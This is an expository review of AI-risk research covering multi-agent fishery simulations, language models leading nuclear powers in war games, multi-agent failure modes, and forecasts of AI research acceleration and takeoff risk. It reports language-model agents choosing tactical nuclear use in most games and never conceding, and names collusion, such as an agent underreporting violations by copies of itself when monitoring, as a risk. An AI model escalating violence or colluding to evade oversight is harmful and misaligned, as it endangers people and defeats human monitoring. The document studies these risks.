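In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, language-model agents share a fishery and must limit their catches or watch it collapse. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended it in September 2026 by letting the agents legislate. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity C:

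new stock = min(C, 2 × (old stock − total catch)).

A full lake of 100 fish can supply 50 a round indefinitely, because the 50 left behind double to 100. Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, which is enough for exactly four agents.

After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and can write laws as short computer programs. Laws can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tests each proposed law on a copy of the world, shows the agents the results and holds a vote. A law that passes runs automatically in every later round. Rehm ran every condition five times with each of eight language models, for 40 runs per condition.

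When fish were plentiful, the group reached the end without anyone starving in 21 runs without laws and 30 runs with them, but the difference is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons (p = 0.21). In the harshest version, laws made almost no difference. One group avoided starvation when groups could make laws, and none did when they couldn't.

The agents proposed a remedy but almost always rejected it. Proposals to expel someone named in the preview made up 17 percent of all proposals, yet fewer than 2 percent of them passed. To find out why, Rehm took one law from an earlier run, changed a few details and put it to about 2,400 further votes. Agents approved an immediate expulsion 8 percent of the time when the preview named the victim, but 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would happen in a later round and the preview therefore showed no effects.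 Two thirds of the explanations given for votes on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so most agents understood what they were voting on.

Wording mattered even more in another set of votes. Under the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 percent of the time after reading a note about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest.

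The repeated votes are strong evidence about how AI agents behave, because they come from a controlled experiment on actual models. A company that lets AI agents approve one another's changes should test both the agents and what the approval screen shows them. The experiment is weaker evidence about how a future society of AI agents would treat its members, because it used variations on only one law and a single sentence can reverse the agents' disposition. It would be even weaker evidence about human fishing communities.

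Rehm also tried two ways of helping the groups that faced the harshest conditions: letting the agents reason at greater length and giving them a stocked treasury. Each raised survival without starvation from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40. The survival rates were equal, but every success with longer reasoning involved expelling members, whereas ten of the 11 groups that succeeded with a treasury kept all five.

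### Simulated nuclear crises

In simulations of international crises, the language models may stand in for presidents or serve as examples of the systems that a president's staff might consult.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more severe one.

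Claude crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Time pressure may explain the difference, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and there were few games of either kind.

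A much larger study seems to contradict these results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results.

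Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games in which a model crossed the threshold at least once, and a game lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2 percent chance on each of 16 independent turns would produce nuclear use in 28 percent of games. The rest probably reflects the setting. Payne's models faced a rival that was also escalating, and they could win or lose, whereas the models in the benchmark answered isolated questions with up to five options. Testing a model on single questions may therefore miss behaviour that develops only when agents respond to each other.

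The benchmark is better at showing how much answers vary by chance. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. On average, the models also chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap could reflect stereotypes about the countries or real differences in their military doctrine, and the study can't separate the two. When answers vary this much between runs, 21 games are too few to support fine distinctions between the "personalities" Payne describes in the three models.

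Neither study had people face the same decisions. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That is a reason to doubt that language models can stand in for presidents. They are more relevant as examples of advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, so the more likely danger is that a language model shapes the options a leader sees. A simulation of that danger needs a separate decision-maker, preferably human, who receives the model's advice and can ignore it.

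### Three failures to look for

Researchers who simulate groups of AI agents need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure, which the table applies to the imaginary AI company.

| Failure | Definition | What a simulation could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | How often one agent reopens access that another has just closed |
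| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | How much two customers' agents lose compared with a deal both would have accepted |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people do not want them to | Whether an agent reports fewer violations by copies of itself than by other models |

The nuclear games are about conflict, while the agents in the fishery share an interest in saving the stock but disagree over who must leave. None of the simulations described here was designed to detect collusion. The Concordia Contest rewarded the skill that collusion requires, since an agent that quickly finds mutual gains with strangers could also find them with a market competitor or with the system it is supposed to monitor.

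Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, difficulty in making credible commitments, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, and the possibility that a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has. The effects of several of these factors may appear only in large populations or over long periods, so finding no failures among five agents over 12 rounds would be weak reassurance.

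Some harms occur without any of the agents failing. In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Leibo (2024) gives the example of AI assistants that book tables at many restaurants and later cancel all but one. A person could always have done this, but it took too much effort. Once assistants make it easy, restaurants have to charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone, and everyone loses a convenient custom. Leibo calls this an equilibrium selection risk. A social arrangement depended on some action being difficult, and technology has made it easy. Researchers can look for such risks in a simulation by making an action easier and watching whether the arrangement survives, provided that the simulation includes the restaurants as well as the assistants.

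### Do better agents make better simulations?

Leibo, who helped develop Concordia, recommends agent-based models for studying these risks because the models will improve as their agents do, and so cover more and more of the world. This is persuasive when the agents are samples, because researchers can put the newest language model into an old simulation, run it again and see what has changed.

When language models stand in for people, a more capable model may imitate them less accurately. For example, an agent capable enough to work out the best strategy for each version of the AI race experiment would not have reproduced the participants' choices, which barely changed with the level of risk.

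Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations in which language models represented people in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* In 22 of them, the main evidence of realism was purely subjective, such as someone's opinion that the behaviour looked believable. Most of the studies relied on a single run. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, because they add a component that nobody understands. Schelling's model of segregation is informative because readers can see exactly why the neighbourhoods separate, and a simulation loses that advantage when its agents are language models.

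*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results can depend on trivial choices. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and were told to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. With GPT-5.2, presenting the agents' description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change shifted cooperation by about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Other choices, such as how the program presented the history of the game, had little effect on GPT-5.2.

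Ye and colleagues agree that every research method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, but point out that other fields have standard ways of checking for this and that simulations with language models do not. They propose stricter checks for stronger claims, with the strictest for policy advice. By that standard, the insurance study needs more work. Its difference of 9 percentage points in adoption is small compared with the effects that formatting can have, although the difference should be more stable than either figure alone because the study used the same prompts with and without insurance. Repeating the study with reworded prompts and a second language model would test whether the difference holds.

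When the simulated agents are samples of the AI systems under study, their sensitivity to prompts is a property of those systems, since deployed agents also get their instructions in some format. Researchers should therefore use the prompts a company uses in deployment.

When language models stand in for people, they may vary too little. If one model runs 300 simulated firms, the firms may all react alike where 300 real boards would disagree. Larooij and Törnberg mention a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed earlier votes on a comment more strongly than people do, and they warn that language models often exaggerate stereotypes of social groups. The same lack of variety may be realistic in a simulation of deployed AI agents, because millions of them could be copies of a few models. Hammond and colleagues list this as a danger because the copies may all fail at once.

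Answers recalled from training data are harder to rule out. Language models are trained on many papers about the prisoner's dilemma, and Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it invalid simply to ask one to play. Some researchers disguise the game with a new story. The same doubt applies to Payne's finding that the models' behaviour supports Schelling's ideas about commitment, because Schelling's work is probably in their training data. Recall is less of a problem when predicting a deployed adviser's advice in a familiar kind of crisis than in an unfamiliar one, because the adviser would have been trained on the same texts.

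Comparing the agents directly with people would answer some of these criticisms, but only if the comparison covers the behaviour being studied. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who simulate social media often compare the style of the agents' posts with that of real ones, even though their question was how users would react to a change in the platform. The AI race experiment allows a more relevant test. Researchers could have several language models play the same game, with the instructions worded in different ways, and compare the average and spread of their choices with those of the 340 participants. The models would need to have been trained before the results appeared.

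## Where the numbers come from

Modellers of AI risk get their numbers in four ways. A measured number comes from counting or testing something, such as the share of exam questions an AI answers correctly. An inferred number is derived from measurements using further assumptions. An elicited number is an expert's judgment, and an assumed number is one the modeller chooses. All four look alike in an equation, so the table sorts the most important inputs by origin.

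| Input | Kind | Best current source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Measured so far, assumed for later years | Epoch AI's estimates, which fit the 2.6-fold yearly growth in Kwa's model | Nobody knows when spending will level off, and Gan assumes fourfold growth |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Inferred | Kwa's figure of fivefold growth a year | An educated guess based on other models and conversations |
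| Share of research automated | Elicited | Kwa's range of 25 to 50 percent for January 2026 | Researchers have no agreed list of tasks to take a share of |
| Uplift | Inferred | METR's study of Anthropic | One company, which redacted most of the best evidence |
| Returns to research | Inferred | Forethought's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6 | The range covers both an accelerating and a slowing feedback loop |
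| Hazard rate | Elicited | The AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff | No past catastrophe to check it against |
| Value of winning | Assumed | Gan's prize, worth half of the industry's value | Nobody has observed what a winner would gain |

### Progress at Anthropic

The most important new measurement is the November 2026 estimate by METR's researchers that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

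This conclusion rests on several kinds of number. The test scores are measurements. METR inferred from them that the growth rate is 1.9 times the old one, a figure that depends on which AI systems are included. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes systems that Anthropic has not released. The share of the acceleration due to AI is largely a judgment. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR put it at around 80 percent, with a lot of uncertainty.

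If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used for their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it has tripled. Lifland and colleagues had assumed a speed-up of 1.2 for May, so at the low end of METR's range the evidence for rapid change since then would disappear.

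METR gave reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

METR's researchers interviewed about 15 staff and saw data on computing power, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything in it that was not already public. METR could disclose that its conclusions relied on redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions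 as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap" but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a range of 1.3 to 3 is too narrow. METR reported disagreement within its team.

### What agents finish and what they invent

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In a breakdown by type of work, the estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

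These rates apply only to the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. OpenAI warned that researchers' choice of tasks may have changed as the agents improved, as iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose agents only monitored training runs and wrote code for running models, with success rates fixed at 79 and 25 percent. If monitoring grew from 10 to 40 percent of tasks, overall success would rise from 30 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers might also give better agents harder work, which would hide real progress.

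OpenAI also asked its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. People may answer more carefully when asked about a painful trade than when asked about productivity, although OpenAI's question was hypothetical.

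The two companies' capability trends also differ. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since August 2025 has averaged 16.4 points a year, 17 percent more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic's pace, by contrast, has nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because the index versions and periods differ, but it is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

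Agents did badly in a test of open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a group based at Princeton gave agents the main questions of two papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The group chose unpublished papers so that the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor data, and they left more than half of one budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

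These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. But they are a problem for any model that uses a single number for the share of research automated. An AI could do most of the coding and still contribute few of the ideas, so OpenAI's 46 percent would be the wrong measure for this parameter.

### From more code to more research

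In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) concluded from the increase that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and used standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

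A simple formula illustrates how much depends on such assumptions. Let research output be code^w × other work^(1−w), where w is the weight of coding, which is assumed rather than measured, and hold other work constant. The measured eightfold increase in code then gives 2.8 times as much research if w is a half, twice as much if it is a third, and 1.5 times as much if it is a fifth. If half of the code now being merged is padding, the 2.8 falls to 2.

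A randomised trial would avoid these assumptions by comparing people's work with and without AI. METR has run such trials with software developers, but METR (2026) explained in February that its latest data had become unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of those who gain most from AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also hard to measure how long each task took.

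Lifland and colleagues put the trial's results at between 1.04 and 1.2 times normal speed. They also had an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo weighed these and chose 2 as the starting uplift for the simple forecast that puts an automated coder in May 2028. With everything else the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

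### From 2028 to 2049

Twenty months is a modest spread for such different evidence. Kwa found that changing one parameter in the original AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before.

Past data do little to constrain it. Suppose time horizons doubled three times in the last 18 months, and AI needs ten more doublings before it can do all of a company's coding. The table shows three patterns that fit this history. For simplicity, it measures each doubling in months rather than in effective compute.

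| Each doubling takes | Length of the last three doublings | Time needed for ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time than the one before | 6.6, 6.0 and 5.4 months | 2.6 years |
| The same time | 6.0, 6.0 and 6.0 months | 5.0 years |
| 10 percent more time | 5.4, 6.0 and 6.6 months | 9.6 years |

The three histories differ by at most about five weeks per doubling, a difference that errors in measuring time horizons can easily hide, but the forecasts differ by seven years. Choosing parameters by their fit to the past would not rule out any of the three patterns, so modellers would choose between them based on their own expectations. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025, treats a slowdown in 2026 and 2027 as the most likely continuation of the trend but accepts that growth could instead become faster than exponential.

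More data would separate the patterns, but METR's test is running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a time horizon of around 40 hours at a 50 percent success rate, while the longest task in the test takes 30 hours. Scores on automatically checked tasks can also mislead. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

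The people who built the AI Futures Model also disagree about its parameters. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their dates for a 90 percent chance were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. These forecasts also included judgments from outside the model, but all three forecasters had the same equations and evidence.

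A parameter is worth measuring better when it is both uncertain and influential. In Kwa's model, the two that stand out are β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v, which sets how readily better AI turns into more automation. Across Kwa's range for v, moving from 50 to 73 percent automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumed for early 2026, moving from 50 to 99 percent would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The division of research between labour and computing power matters much less, because both are growing fast.

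### Asking experts

When nobody can measure a quantity, modellers ask experts to estimate it. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for collecting these estimates without letting the most senior or confident person decide. The organiser defines each question precisely enough that an observer could later determine the answer. Each expert answers alone, usually with a low value, a high value and a best guess. The organiser then shows everyone the answers and reasons without names, lets the experts revise, and combines the results. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works roughly this way.

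Some organisers also test the experts, using a method developed by Roger Cooke. The experts answer additional questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the organiser gives more weight to those whose ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. This protects against the common problem of overconfidence, where the truth falls outside experts' 90 percent ranges much more than one time in ten. The method helps less with AI catastrophe, because the test questions have to be about something else. An expert who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether AI would seize power.

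People's estimates also stay too close to any number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Experts on AI risk have usually seen many published probabilities, so asking them separately does not make their answers independent. Kokotajlo, for example, partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast uplift is growing.

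Expert estimates are also subject to selection bias. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely have more reason to study it, and those who think the idea absurd seldom answer long questionnaires about it. Averaging more experts' estimates reduces random error but not this bias. A modeller can at least recruit people with different views and report their answers separately.

Surveys of AI companies' own staff have further weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but their work had taken 19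 percent longer.

A biased survey can still be useful for measuring change. If staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles whenever the true gain does. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. Kokotajlo used this reasoning but settled on five months per doubling, longer than the surveys implied. The reasoning fails if the bias grows, for instance because staff become more enthusiastic with each new model.

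### How one estimate became a result

Several of Gan's papers calibrate to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, a figure from a worked example. Gan also notes that Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The match is weak confirmation because the two sources are not clearly independent.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the 75 percent also helps determine how strongly labs compete. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. At that speed, the two risk targets and Gan's other assumptions imply that a month's delay by all three labs would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the others' losses can explain why labs would turn down a reduction of up to 0.0075. Gan set the strength of the competition for the prize to account for the remaining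 0.075.

This calculation uses no data on how AI companies compete. If labs raced for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, the procedure would still attribute their racing to competition. Gan acknowledges that the calibration largely determines one of the paper's findings, that 94 percent of the extra pressure to race comes from the prize.

Gan also repeated the analysis with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the table compares the results. The share due to the prize depends on whether Gan removes the prize before or after making each lab count the full damage from its own research, so the table includes both orders.

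| Result | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the risk difference due to the prize, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The conclusion that a common rule is much safer than a race still holds. It also holds for full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months, where the risk is 66 to 79 percent with racing and less than 10 percent with a common rule. But the prize can no longer be called the main cause of the danger, because at 25 percent it explains less than half of the difference on average.

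Gan's calibration fails if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8 percent. Labs would then exceed the assumed racing speed even without a prize, so no strength of competition can reproduce it. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is below that limit. The surveys that produced this estimate did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who believes the risk from one is that low cannot use the calibration. It also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months.

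The results also depend on how productive safety research is. If it did not reduce later hazard, a delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. If safety research is three quarters as productive as Gan's fitted value, racing labs put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk reaches 89 percent. The fitted value is based on the AI Futures Project's other judgment, that the risk is 40 percent with safety assessments.

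Different parameter values can produce the same racing speed but different policy conclusions. The assumed racing speed fixes only the product of the prize's size and how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning it. Gan sets the prize at half the industry's value. Labs would race just as hard for a prize worth a quarter if arrival dates mattered twice as much, but if one lab then slowed down slightly, its rivals would speed up. With a prize worth three quarters, they would slow down too. One half is the boundary between these cases, where rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown. Whether a cautious lab can get its rivals to slow down by slowing slightly itself therefore depends on a prize size that Gan assumed.

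### Data that developers hold

Developers cannot measure the probability of catastrophe, but they have data that could narrow several other ranges. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use AI. The November study drew on further data, including past records of efficiency, computing power and headcount.

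Those records would help most in estimating β. Suppose software became 25 times as efficient over two years, at a steady percentage rate. If research effort had to grow fourfold to keep up that rate, β is about 0.43, and if tenfold, about 0.72. Kwa's range runs from 0.3 to 1, so a reliable record of effort and efficiency could rule out much of it. The calculation requires the total research effort, including experiments and the work done by AI, and only the company can add that up.

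To estimate v, a company could run its older models on the tasks its staff now give the newest one. The difference in success rates would show how much each improvement in AI increases automation, and it wouldn't be affected by the changing mix of tasks that complicates OpenAI's figures. Kwa also suggests having independent judges rate the difficulty and outcome of real work sessions with agents, which would give the share of tasks automated without relying on opinion polls.

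Publishing all this could help rivals, as McCandlish warned. An outside evaluator with access to the records could instead publish estimates of β and v with their margins of error. Competitors would learn how steeply returns diminish, but not which methods produced the gains.

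## How a model of an unprecedented event can be tested

Better data can reduce the uncertainty in a model's inputs, but the equations may still be wrong, or the program may not match them. Modellers therefore need to verify the program, by checking that it does what its author intended, and validate the intended model, by comparing it with the real system.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, failed verification. It included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 once AI could do all coding. Lifland meant the gain (the multiplier minus one) to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the gain would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, and the multiplier 1.87. The program instead applied the constant factor to the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06,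 so simulated research ran 64 percent too fast at that point. Correcting this mistake alone delayed the forecast date by about nine months.

Anyone who knew what Lifland intended could have found the mistake without data about AI. Validation means checking whether the gain grows by a constant factor. Lifland thought it did because of an intuition that doubling the gain is about equally hard at every level. If that intuition is wrong, even a program with no coding errors will give wrong dates.

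### Tests that need no catastrophe

Modellers can run five tests before the event they are worried about.

| Test | What the modeller does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing parts separately | Compares one equation or input with its own data | That part is sound within the range of the data |
| Reproducing known patterns | Compares the output with facts that played no role in setting the parameters | The parts together can produce the right kind of behaviour, though other models might too |
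| Backtesting | Uses only the data available at some past date, then predicts what came next | The model would have worked in that period |
| Near-term forecasting | Publishes predictions before anyone knows the outcome | The model works for those quantities over that length of time |
| Independent rebuilding | Has someone else write the model again from its description | The results do not come from a programming mistake or an unstated choice |

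Murray and colleagues tested their ransomware model against a known pattern, the total of worldwide ransom payments. The model's total was about right, but a model with half as many attackers who each succeed twice as often would produce a similar total.

Backtests are easy to pass by accident, because someone who builds a model in 2026 and tests it against 2024 already knows what happened that year and will have dropped any equation that got it badly wrong. Near-term forecasts avoid this problem, but they count as evidence for a model only if they beat a simple rule, such as extending last year's trend, since almost any model does well while a trend continues.

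Rebuilding a model catches mistakes its makers have stopped noticing, but not assumptions that both versions share. If both versions assume that chip supply will keep growing, a shortage will make them both wrong.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived the equations of the *AI 2027* timelines model from its code and ran them backwards in time. They implied that in 2022 AI was multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6. This is impossible, because the multiplier is defined so that research without AI has a speed of 1, and it resulted from a mistake in the program. The model's curves also fitted the measured time horizons of earlier AI systems poorly.

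The AI Futures Project replied in late 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Once the program was corrected, the model's main curve fitted the past much better. The project admitted that this was luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

titotal also objected to the shape of that curve, to which the model gave 45 percent weight. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all later doublings, however many, fit into

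4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

after which the time horizon is infinite. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. An AI that could only do tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could do tasks of 15 minutes.

The project replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, the 15-nanosecond AI would need about 16 years for its first doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that a user who changes only one of the two inputs will get a misleading answer.

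The project gave two arguments for a curve of this general kind. First, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point. Second, long tasks depend on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubted the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than long ones. Even if both arguments are right, the shortening need not be 10 percent or have already begun. When Lifland later estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied, his estimates suggested that the formula was too aggressive at short time horizons.

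The most general objection was that the data were not enough to choose between curves. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to the same time horizons. They matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The project agreed with this point.

With Lifland's parameters, the corrections from titotal and Johnson and a few from the project itself moved the median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply) from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. Checking the model moved its median by more than two years, so it did not justify the confidence that many readers had placed in it. But a 30 percent chance was still high enough to matter, so the critique weakened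 the warning less than it weakened the model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by a third party, similarly accepts titotal's technical points but disputes the conclusion that people should not base decisions on such models.

### How the forecasts have done

Davidson's 2023 model shows that inputs alone can make a forecast date wrong. With the values Davidson chose, it put human-level AI at about 2040, or 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's data to compare the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020. With updated inputs, the same equations give about 2030. Testing the inputs separately in this way shows which numbers to replace, but it does not confirm the equations, since nobody has yet seen whether human-level AI arrives around 2030.

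In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The change came mostly from new equations rather than new evidence about AI. The new equations gave smaller AI-driven speed-ups before coding is fully automated. The forecasts then moved earlier, as the table shows. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the January and April dates.

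| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November, both expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Three revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a bias towards late dates. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, and the revision before these had gone the other way.

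Some of the revisions were not based on measurements. In April, Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This may have been good judgment, but it makes the forecasting model harder to test, because its makers can adjust a requirement whenever the output looks wrong to them.

The project also tracks the pace of events against the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated the pace at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's in April and, as Lifland and colleagues reported, at 70 to 90 percent in August. At 65 percent, events that take two years in the scenario take about three in reality. This is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, although the project assessed its own work.

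Evidence from November revealed a larger error. The speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the fastest of their model-based forecasts from August had given that result less than a 4 percent chance. The unexpected speed-up was in the part of the model that they had made slower in 2025. They were right to correct the old program, but the dates that resulted from the correction now look too late.

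An outcome to which a model assigned a 4 percent probability is evidence for rival models that assigned it a higher one, but it does not refute the model, because such outcomes occur once in 25 tries. A rival that had assigned the same outcome a 40 percent probability would now deserve at least ten times as much weight, relative to the AI Futures Model, as before. This assumes that METR's estimate is right. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up is only about 1.2, which would not have been surprising.

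Other forecasters made the same mistake. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic, which could see its own data, had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more. So part of the failure was due to a lack of information rather than a fault in the equations.

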